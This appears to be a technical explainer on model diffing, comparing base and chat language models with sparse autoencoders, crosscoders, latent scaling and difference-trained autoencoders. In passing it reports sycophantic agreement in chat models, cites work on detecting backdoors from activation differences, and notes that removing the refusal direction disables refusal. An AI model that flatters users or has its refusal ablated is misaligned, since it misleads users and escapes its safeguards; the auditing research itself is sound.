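# Finding what chat training adds to a language model: alternatives to joint crosscoders

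## Sparse autoencoders, crosscoders and the question of what chat training adds

Model diffing compares two related neural networks by their internal workings as well as their outputs. The most common comparison is between a base language model and the chat model made from it. The base model has only been pretrained, meaning it has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The chat model is the same network after further training on example conversations and on judgements of which answers people prefer. Researchers want to know which concepts in the chat model came from that further training and which it inherited from the base model.

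Behaviour alone doesn't settle whether chat training adds something new or amplifies what the base model already does. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares the base and chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. The base model produced gibberish on prompts in chat format, which contain special markers separating the user's turn from the model's. On plain-text versions of introspective questions, it used the word "experience" at a rate of 15%, against 35% for the chat model. The rate for "philosophy" was below the study's noise floor of 9% in the base model and 34% in the chat model. Chat training seems to have amplified the use of "experience" and introduced the use of "philosophy", though the change of prompt format could explain part of either gap.

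*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studies the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that produce a model's tendency to agree with the user. The ten strongest early heads in the chat model had an average effect of 0.116 there and 0.051 in the base model. So the mechanism existed before chat training, which roughly doubled its strength.

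There is also a practical reason to compare models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, point out that a behavioural test catches only what its designers thought to test for. They suggest that diffing could have flagged the overly sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 before release, though they have not shown this. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea to 2018, when OpenAI's Clarity team proposed reviewing models the way programmers review software, by reading what changed since the last version. Chat training uses far less computation than pretraining, so Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect it to leave most of the network's mechanisms unchanged, which would leave few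 changes to review.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model of this kind is a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running sum, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is the value of that sum at one layer for one token. It is a vector, or list of numbers, with 2,304 entries in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers. The base and chat versions have the same shape, so running the same text through both gives a pair of activations for every token.

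The 2,304 entries mean little individually. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) starts from two hypotheses that would explain this. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept (a "feature") as a direction in activation space. Under the superposition hypothesis, it represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular to each other. Cosine similarity, the standard measure of how closely two directions agree, is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones.

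A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network designed to recover these directions. It holds a long list of directions, called the dictionary, and rewrites each activation as a sum of only a few of them. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent and is meant to capture a feature, though it may do so badly or not at all.

Given an activation $\mathbf{x}$, the encoder first computes a strength for every latent $i$:

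$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then multiplies each strength by the latent's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and adds up the results, together with a constant vector $\mathbf{b}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

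Training adjusts all the weights to lower a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is the L1 penalty, which grows linearly with each strength and so drives most strengths to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Without the factor $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$, training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

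Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

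The L1 penalty makes latent activations smaller than the strengths of the concepts they represent. Suppose a concept is present at strength $a$, and a single latent with a direction of length 1 represents it with activation $f \ge 0$. Minimising $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$ gives $f = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if the concept is weaker than $\lambda/2$.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. For a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest strengths across the whole batch and sets the rest to zero. Tokens use $k$ latents on average, but a token carrying little information can use one while another uses more than 80. Each active latent counts equally toward the limit, however strong it is. After training, a fixed threshold estimated from the training batches replaces this selection, so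 that a token's strengths don't depend on the other tokens in its batch.

### One dictionary for two models

An SAE describes one model. To compare two, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary for both at once. Write $\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}$ for the two activations on the same token. The encoder reads both and produces one shared strength per latent:

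$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{base}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{e}_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}} + b_j\right)$$

Each latent has two decoder directions, $\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$, and the crosscoder reconstructs each model's activation from its own set. The loss adds the two reconstruction errors to a penalty on the sum of the two decoder lengths:

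$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

If a concept exists only in the chat model, its base direction has nothing to reconstruct and should shrink to zero length. The crosscoder's test of shared against new is therefore the relative decoder norm (a vector's norm is its length). Minder and colleagues compute it from $C$, the length of the latent's chat direction, and $B$, the length of its base direction:

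$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{C - B}{2\max(B, C)}$$

They call a latent chat-only at 0.9 or above, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only at 0.1 or below. A chat-only latent's base direction is therefore at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. Jiralerspong and Bricken use a simpler ratio, the length of one model's direction divided by the sum of both lengths. The two measures agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not in between, so a cut-off from one study cannot be applied directly to the other.

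Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' relative norms formed three clear clusters. Between four and five thousand latents were exclusive to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared. Most shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, but a few thousand had very low or even negative alignment. The team suspected that these represented old concepts used in new ways. They could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents.

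Researchers can use steering to test whether a latent affects what the model writes, which a long decoder direction does not prove. They add a multiple of the latent's direction to the activation while the model runs, then read the output. Minder and colleagues did this with a chat-only latent in Gemma 2 2B that fires on requests for harmful instructions. When asked how to make cheese, the steered chat model first replied that it "cannot provide instructions for making cheese at home", but then gave some.

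Another check works on the model's predictions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $t$ and is zero only when the two distributions match. Minder and colleagues take a base activation, add the chat-side contributions of a chosen set of latents, and pass the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. If this greatly reduces the KL divergence from the unmodified chat model's predictions, those latents account for much of the difference between the two models.

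### Why researchers looked for alternatives

The relative decoder norm can be misleading because the L1 penalty can push it to 1 for a concept that both models have. Minder and colleagues describe two ways this happens.

They call one of these "complete shrinkage". Suppose a concept contributes 2 units to chat activations and 0.4 to base activations whenever it appears, and $\lambda/2$ is 0.5. By the arithmetic above, the penalty reduces each contribution by up to 0.5, leaving 1.5 in the chat model and zero in the base model. The latent looks chat-only, and the base model's 0.4 becomes part of the reconstruction error.

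The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. A shared latent with strength $\alpha$ adds $\alpha(\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\|)$ to the sparsity penalty. Two exclusive latents, each firing at $\alpha$ and each holding one of the same directions, add $\alpha\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\| + \alpha\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\|$. The reconstruction and the penalty are the same in both cases, so the loss does not favour the shared latent, which is the correct solution.

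BatchTopK weakens both effects. It doesn't penalize decoder length, and it counts the split version as two active latents where one would do. On Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents. Minder and colleagues judged 67.1% of them false using latent scaling, which compares how much of each model's activations a latent explains. The BatchTopK crosscoder produced 134 chat-only latents, of which one was false. The improvement was smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, where the false share fell from 49.5% to 13.4%.

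BatchTopK does not remove the crosscoder's preference for shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. When dictionary slots are scarce, the crosscoder learns this latent instead of a chat-only latent that lowers the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive latents in Anthropic's models fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated contexts. Their explanation is that an exclusive latent has to be useful in many contexts to be learned at all. Experiments on synthetic data support this. The gap in firing rates disappeared with 4,096 latents for 450 true features and returned with 1,024 latents for 700 features. Real dictionaries are far too small to avoid the problem.

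Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models. The interpretable ones had similar content in both models, so even the base model had "exclusive" latents about chatbot behaviour. There would be little reason to expect this if exclusive latents recorded what chat training added. The symmetry did not appear in the team's basic synthetic data or in an open replication by Connor Kissane and colleagues, and the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues had more than twice as many chat-only latents as base-only ones.

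One plausible explanation, according to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, is that both models have the concept but use it in somewhat different contexts, so the crosscoder represents it with two separate latents. Minder and colleagues found evidence of this duplication in their L1 crosscoder, which contained 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent with a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of those pairs fired mainly in different contexts, and their chat-only latents would reflect a changed use of a concept the base model already had.

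Some researchers have modified the crosscoder to fix its flaws. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve part of the dictionary for each model. On synthetic data, this recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts but also produced more false ones. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss term that prioritises directions that change between the models. But loosening the preference for shared latents can bring back the old artefacts. When Minder and colleagues let each model choose its top latents independently, they got more chat-only latents and more decoupling, but no more latents that were genuinely chat-specific.

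Other researchers have dropped the joint dictionary. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) ask in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* whether crosscoders should remain the default. The alternatives differ in the data and compute they need. The compute differs because training an SAE takes a lot of it and few SAEs are public, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*.

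- A chat SAE scored against the base model needs chat activations for training, and then activations from both models on the same text for the scoring.
- A diff-SAE trains on the chat activation minus the base activation, so it needs paired activations from the start.
- An unchanged base SAE needs no new training, only the activations of both models on text where they might differ.
- Stage-wise diffing, which Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, introduced, starts from a base SAE and fine-tunes it on chat data and chat-model activations to see which latents move.
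- Matching needs two SAEs, each trained on its own model's activations, and a way of pairing their latents by direction or by activation on a common text.

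## What counts as a new feature, and how latent scaling measures it

Researchers who ask what chat training added can mean several different changes by "new", and a method that detects one of them may miss another. To keep the changes apart, take a single concept and write its contribution to each model's activation on token $x$ as a strength times a direction of length 1:

$$a_{\text{base}}(x)\,\mathbf{u}_{\text{base}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_{\text{chat}}(x)\,\mathbf{u}_{\text{chat}}$$

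Chat training could have made any of these changes:

- It created the direction. The base model has nothing there, so $a_{\text{base}}$ is zero on every token.
- It put an old direction to use in new contexts. The directions match, but $a_{\text{chat}}$ is above zero on some tokens where $a_{\text{base}}$ is zero.
- It made an old direction stronger or weaker in the same contexts, so that $a_{\text{chat}} = g\,a_{\text{base}}$ for some gain $g$.
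- It turned an old direction, so that the cosine similarity of $\mathbf{u}_{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{u}_{\text{chat}}$ is below 1.

There is some evidence for each of the changes to old directions. Minder and colleagues found pairs of near-identical chat-only and base-only latents in their L1 crosscoder. In a few of these pairs, the two latents almost never fired strongly on the same token, which suggests that the two models may use one direction for different purposes. They also found that activations in Gemma 2 2B have larger norms overall in the chat model than in the base model, so a gain somewhat above 1 may be ordinary.

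It is harder to measure how much a latent's direction turns between the base and chat models. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of shared latents had base and chat directions with a cosine above 0.9 (an angle of less than 26 degrees), compared with 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Both crosscoders describe the same layer of the same two models, so at least some of the apparent turning must come from the crosscoder.

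One feature can also change in several ways at once. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies reasoning training, which raises the same question as chat training. It compares Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version trained to write out its reasoning. The reasoning model often backtracks, dropping one line of argument and trying another, typically after a word like "wait".

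The team ran the reasoning model's own text through both models. To get a direction for each model, they took the average activation roughly 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack and subtracted the average over comparable positions in all the text. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model induced backtracking about as well as adding the reasoning model's own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.74, which is an angle of about 42 degrees.

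The direction already exists in the base model, though partly rotated, but the backtracking behaviour is new, probably because later layers of the reasoning model respond to the direction in a way that the base model's layers do not. Comparing activations at one layer can't reveal this change. The result covers a single model. The direction is also present on many tokens with no backtrack nearby, so Ward and colleagues treat it as one component of the mechanism.

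### Why a good reconstruction does not rule out new directions

An obvious test for new directions is to measure how well a base SAE reconstructs chat activations. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Feature Drift* for six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Unexplained variance rose by about 5% when they switched from web text to chat text, and by another 2–3% when they switched from the base model to the chat model.

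They then looked at the tokens where the two models' activations differed most. Only 10% to 50% of the latents active in either model were active in both. They acknowledge that the low overlap could mean the base SAE represents the chat model badly, but reject that explanation because the reconstruction is good. They conclude that fine-tuning changes when existing features fire and does not create new ones.

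That step is weak, because a new direction can be too small to affect the score much. If a new concept accounts for 1% of the variance in chat activations, a dictionary that misses it loses only one percentage point. In the team's own figures, the SAE's squared error on tokens where the models diverged was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the base and chat activations. This error was comparable in size to the whole difference under study, so it could include new directions that the SAE missed.

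A large dictionary can also approximate a new direction by combining old ones. Suppose it contains perpendicular unit vectors $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$, and chat training creates a concept along $\mathbf{n} = (\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2)/\sqrt{2}$. When the concept appears at strength $a$, the SAE can activate both old latents at $a/\sqrt{2}$ and reconstruct it perfectly. The reconstruction would be the same if the chat model had no new concept and was using the two old ones together.

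Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that real dictionaries have this kind of structure. They trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one to see whether those directions were sums of simpler parts. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and the parts resembled latents in smaller SAEs. A dictionary with no Einstein latent could therefore still approximate the Einstein direction by combining other latents.

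One example is the "refusal direction", a chat model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs of equal size for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one trained on web text and the other on chats. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat-text SAE. Someone with only the web-text SAE would see dozens of loosely related latents instead of a single latent for refusal.

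Both SAEs describe the same model, so chat training can't explain this difference. The text used to train the SAE even mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chats reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text.

Galichin and colleagues tried something similar in Gemma 2 2B, using the 64 base-SAE latents whose activity in the chat model rose most on harmful requests. The best combination of these latents had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it accounted for about a quarter of the direction's squared length ($0.51^2 \approx 0.26$). Removing this approximate direction still disabled refusal about as well as removing the true one, so the part built from base-SAE latents matters to behaviour. The remaining three-quarters could be new, or could be something already in the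 base model that the 64 latents did not capture.

The opposite mistake is to treat a concept as new because the base dictionary has no latent for it. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small. The larger SAEs had latents that the smaller ones lacked, and adding these to a smaller SAE generally improved its reconstructions. Since the SAEs were all trained on the same model, the lack of a latent in one dictionary is poor evidence that the model lacks the feature.

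### How latent scaling works

In latent scaling, Minder and colleagues take a latent found using the chat model and measure how much of it is present in the base model's activations, without using the base dictionary.

Let the latent have direction $\mathbf{d}$ and strength $f_i$ on token $i$. For each model $m$, base or chat, latent scaling finds the multiple $\beta$ of the latent's contribution that best fits the activations $\mathbf{h}_i^m$:

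$$\beta^m = \underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_i \left\|\beta f_i\,\mathbf{d} - \mathbf{h}_i^m\right\|^2$$

Expanding the square gives a quadratic in $\beta$:

$$\beta^2\,\|\mathbf{d}\|^2 \sum_i f_i^2 \;-\; 2\beta \sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i^m) \;+\; \text{constant}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the closed form:

$$\beta^m = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i^m)}{\|\mathbf{d}\|^2 \sum_i f_i^2}$$

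The score ν is the ratio of the two multiples. The strengths and the direction are the same in both, so the denominators cancel:

$$\nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}} = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{base}})}{\sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{chat}})}$$

The product $\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ measures how far an activation extends along the latent's direction. ν compares this between the two models, giving more weight to tokens on which the latent fires strongly and none to tokens on which it doesn't fire. If the base model used the direction in some context and chat training ended that use, ν won't show it.

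Minder and colleagues interpret β using a simplified case in which the latent is either on or off, and the concept is either absent from an activation or present at strength $\alpha$. Then β equals $\alpha$ times the probability that the concept is present when the latent is on. β therefore combines strength and frequency, so a base model with the concept at half strength on every token where the latent is on gets the same β as one with the concept at full strength on half of those tokens.

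### What different changes do to ν

Dumas, Minder and Nanda use a cut-off of 0.3, and call a latent chat-specific if its ν is at or below that. For a latent that matches the chat model's feature exactly, with no other features interfering, the four changes give these values:

| Change made by chat training | ν | Chat-specific at a cut-off of 0.3? |
|---|---|---|
| Created the direction | 0 | Always |
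| Multiplied its strength by $g$ | $1/g$ | If $g$ is about 3.3 or more |
| Added new contexts, with a share $s$ of squared activation still in old ones | $s$ | If $s$ is 0.3 or less |
| Turned it, leaving a cosine of $c$ with the old direction | $c$ | If it turned by about 73 degrees or more |

If $\mathbf{d}$ has length 1, the base activation's component along $\mathbf{d}$ is $f_i$ in old contexts and zero in new ones, so the formula gives ν as the sum of $f_i^2$ over old contexts divided by the sum over all contexts. Suppose a latent fires at strength 1 on 100 tokens in old contexts and at strength 2 on 100 tokens in new ones. The sums are 100 and 500, so ν is 0.2. The latent counts as chat-specific even though its direction is old and half of its firings are in old contexts.

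Moderate changes can also combine to produce a low ν. If the same feature changes in all three ways, ν is $s \times c / g$. A latent with half of its squared activation in old contexts, a cosine of 0.8 and a gain of 1.5 has a ν of about 0.27, though none of these changes alone would have brought it below 0.3. A feature whose only change was to turn as far as the backtracking direction would have a ν of 0.74 and be classified as shared.

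The share $s$ depends on the text as well as on the models. If both models use an old direction on web text but only the chat model uses it in conversations, its ν is zero when measured on conversations alone and rises when web text is added. Minder and colleagues computed their scores for Gemma 2 2B on 50 million tokens of mixed web text and conversations, and a different mixture could have moved some latents across a cut-off.

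About 40% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder fired mainly on the markers that separate turns in a conversation. A base model has had little reason to learn what those markers mean, so a low ν for these latents may partly reflect the base model's unfamiliarity with the markers.

Correlated features push ν in the other direction. Suppose chat training creates a concept along $\mathbf{d}$ that always appears at strength 1. Whenever it appears, both models also have an old concept at strength 2, whose direction has a cosine of 0.3 with $\mathbf{d}$. The old concept contributes $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$ along $\mathbf{d}$ in both models, and the new one adds 1 in the chat model. So ν is $0.6/1.6$, or about 0.38, and $\mathbf{d}$ misses the cut-off even though it is new. Minder and colleagues divide by $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ partly to allow for such overlaps, but here that only lowers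 the value from 0.6, which is $\beta^{\text{base}}$ alone, to 0.38.

The number of latents that count as chat-specific depends a good deal on the cut-off. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, 301 latents scored below 0.2, 979 below 0.4 and 2,035 below 0.6, with no obvious gap in the scores at which to set a threshold.

These counts use a version of latent scaling that Minder and colleagues designed for crosscoders. It computes one score from the crosscoder's reconstructions and another from its reconstruction errors, instead of using the activations themselves. Finding a supposedly chat-only latent in the base reconstruction is a sign of latent decoupling, and finding it in the base error is a sign of complete shrinkage. The team accepted a latent as chat-specific only if it scored below 0.5 on the reconstruction and below 0.2 on the error.

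The scores track something that affects the model's output. When the team used them to rank the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents, the top half brought base activations closer to the chat model's predictions than the bottom half did. Ranking the same latents by relative decoder norm did not identify the useful ones.

But a latent can matter to the output without being new. Minder and colleagues say they cannot distinguish "truly novel latents" from existing ones that now fire on different inputs. One of their chat-only latents fires when a user states something false. It fires strongly on the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and not at all on the claim that it is in Paris. A low ν could mean either that chat training created this direction or that the base model already had a direction for falsehood, which the chat model now applies to users' messages.

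Steering the base model provides a different kind of evidence. Kassem and colleagues add each recovered direction to both the base and fine-tuned models, to test whether the base model already had a capability that it did not normally express. If the base model then shows the behaviour, its later layers must already be able to respond to the direction, although the model may never produce it on its own. A failure is harder to interpret, because steering the base model with the backtracking direction had no effect even though that direction was present in its activations.

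### Scoring a chat SAE against the base model

Latent scaling needs only a direction and a list of strengths, so it doesn't require a crosscoder. Minder and colleagues left open whether latent scaling would find chat-specific latents in other dictionaries. Dumas and colleagues tried it on an SAE trained on the chat model alone, the simplest alternative.

They trained a BatchTopK SAE on layer 13 of the Gemma 2 2B chat model. To score a latent, they take its strengths from the chat activations and compute ν as above, so they don't need a separate dictionary for the base model.

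Latent scaling avoids some problems with comparing dictionaries. Suppose the chat SAE has a single latent for "blue square", while a base SAE would have separate latents for "blue" and "square". A search for a matching base latent would fail, but both components are present in the base activations, so latent scaling would give a ν near 1. If the base model had only one of two equally strong, perpendicular components in the relevant contexts, ν would be 0.5.

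Dumas and colleagues report that latents with a ν of 0.3 or less were highly interpretable and that there were many more of them than in the BatchTopK crosscoder. These also fired about as often as shared latents, whereas a crosscoder's chat-specific latents fire unusually often.

This is probably because training a chat SAE doesn't reward reconstructing the base model, so it doesn't favor shared latents as crosscoder training does. The dictionary can then include a chat-specific concept even if that concept isn't active in very many contexts.

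The larger count is weaker evidence than it looks. The team uses ν both to select latents and to define what it is counting, so the total can include old features that chat training amplified more than threefold or moved mostly into new contexts. An SAE can also split one concept across several latents, so more latents need not mean more concepts. As evidence of interpretability, the team gives example latents but no scored comparison with the crosscoder. These results come from one layer of one small model.

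Dumas and colleagues also point out that the chat SAE tends to miss old features that the chat model uses in new ways. Suppose the base model has a direction for false statements and the chat model starts applying it to users' messages, with 60% of the direction's squared activation remaining in the old contexts. The chat SAE is trained only on the chat model's activations, where the direction is the same in every context, so one latent can cover both the old and new contexts. That latent's ν is 0.6, which hides the new use because it averages over both.

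A crosscoder can lower its error by learning a shared latent for the old contexts and a chat-only latent for the new ones. Each latent has one strength for both models, so a single latent covering every context would add the falsehood direction to the base reconstruction on users' messages, where the base model doesn't have it. The chat-only latent would have a ν near zero, as would a latent for a new direction, so a crosscoder can detect reuse but can't distinguish it from a new direction.

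Researchers could recover some of this information from a chat SAE by computing ν separately for different kinds of text. In the falsehood example, the score would be near 1 on the old contexts and near zero on users' messages. But researchers would have to know which contexts to separate, and they couldn't learn that from a single score.

The chat SAE's chat-specific latents close a modest share of the prediction gap. Dumas and colleagues also objected that the SAE has to represent the entire chat model, most of which was already in the base model, before anyone can look for what changed. They therefore trained another SAE on the difference between the two models' activations.

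## Autoencoders trained on the difference between chat and base activations

Subtracting the base model's activations from the chat model's before training removes whatever the two have in common, so the dictionary doesn't use latents to represent it. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) developed the diff-SAE in *SAE on activation differences* at about the same time as Dumas and colleagues. Both teams used layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, halfway through the model.

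The researchers run the same text through both models and subtract at every token:

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}(x) = \mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x)$$

The SAE then encodes and decodes $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ like an ordinary activation to produce a reconstruction $\hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}}$. Training reduces the squared error $\|\boldsymbol{\delta} - \hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}}\|^2$ while keeping the latent activations sparse. For sparsity, Aranguri and colleagues use BatchTopK, while *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) adds an L1 penalty. The encoder receives only the difference, so it can't distinguish between both models representing cheese equally strongly on a token and neither representing it at all.

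### What cancels and what remains

A concept that contributes $a_{\text{base}}\mathbf{u}_{\text{base}}$ to the base activation and $a_{\text{chat}}\mathbf{u}_{\text{chat}}$ to the chat activation leaves $a_{\text{chat}}\mathbf{u}_{\text{chat}} - a_{\text{base}}\mathbf{u}_{\text{base}}$ in the difference. What that amounts to depends on what chat training did:

| Effect of chat training on the concept | What remains in the difference |
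|---|---|
| None | Zero |
| Created the direction | $a_{\text{chat}}\mathbf{u}$ |
| Put an old direction to use in new contexts | Zero in old contexts, $a_{\text{chat}}\mathbf{u}$ in new ones |
| Multiplied its strength by $g$ | $(g-1)\,a_{\text{base}}\mathbf{u}$ |
| Turned it, with the strength $a$ unchanged | $a(\mathbf{u}_{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{base}})$ |
| Removed it | $-a_{\text{base}}\mathbf{u}$ |

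A diff-SAE improves on a chat SAE in the case in the third row. In the falsehood example, a single chat-SAE latent covered both the old and new uses, which hid the new one. Taking the difference cancels the activations the two models share in the old contexts, so a diff-SAE latent would fire only on users' messages.

The other rows are easier to misread. If chat training halves a concept's strength, the difference contains $-0.5\,a_{\text{base}}\mathbf{u}$. Latent strengths cannot be negative, so the dictionary needs a latent that points along $-\mathbf{u}$. That latent fires on text about the concept, so a researcher who reads only its top examples could wrongly conclude that chat training added the concept.

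When a concept's direction turns moderately between the base and chat models, the difference can be large, and the resulting latent resembles the concept in neither model. Ward and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.74 between the two directions for backtracking. At that value, the difference is $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.74} \approx 0.72$ times as long as the concept's own contribution, and its cosine is only 0.36 with the chat direction and −0.36 with the base direction.

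A change that is the same on every token may not appear in any latent, because the decoder's constant vector $\mathbf{b}$ can absorb it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied this constant part without a dictionary. They used 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as spreading false facts about baking cakes. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the activation difference over 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text. Adding this average to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data, even in reply to unrelated prompts.

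The team suspects overfitting: every training example shared a theme, so the model could lower its loss by always representing that theme. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the effect. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, produced little or no such effect. The average difference between base and chat models therefore reveals little, and the interesting changes are likely to depend on context, which is a reason to train a dictionary on the differences instead of just averaging them.

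### A cross term links the diff-SAE to the crosscoder

The crosscoder and the diff-SAE look like separate inventions, but one extra term in the loss takes a crosscoder most of the way to a diff-SAE. Write $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{chat}} = \mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}}$ for a crosscoder's error on the chat activation, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{base}}$ for its error on the base activation. Subtracting its two reconstructions gives a prediction of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, which is wrong by $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{chat}} - \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{base}}$. The squared length of that error is:

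$$\|\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{chat}} - \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{base}}\|^2 = \|\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \|\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{base}}\|^2 - 2\,\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{chat}}\cdot\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{base}}$$

The two squared terms on the right are the ordinary crosscoder's reconstruction loss. Putting an adjustable weight $\mu$ on the cross term gives a family of losses:

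$$\mathcal{L}_\mu = \|\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \|\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + 2\mu\,\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{chat}}\cdot\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{base}}, \qquad -1 \le \mu \le 0$$

At $\mu = 0$ this is the crosscoder's loss, and at $\mu = -1$ only the squared difference between the two errors is left. If both reconstructions miss the same concept by 5 units in the same direction, the crosscoder's loss is $25 + 25 = 50$, while the loss at $\mu = -1$ is zero.

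Training on the difference removes the crosscoder's bias toward shared latents. In the earlier example, a crosscoder short of dictionary slots learned a shared latent that reduced the loss by 0.6 in each model instead of a chat-only latent that reduced it by 1.0 in one. At $\mu = -1$, learning the shared latent doesn't reduce the loss if the concept contributes identically to both models. The chat-only latent still reduces it by 1.0, provided the base error has no component along the latent's direction.

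A crosscoder at $\mu = -1$ still differs slightly from a diff-SAE because its encoder reads both activations in full. A latent's strength can therefore depend on something that cancels in the subtraction, such as whether both models represent the text as a question. The decoder norms also lose their usual meaning. The reconstruction loss depends only on $\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}$, so adding the same vector to both directions doesn't change the loss. A latent's relative decoder norm could then take almost any value without affecting how well the latent describes the difference.

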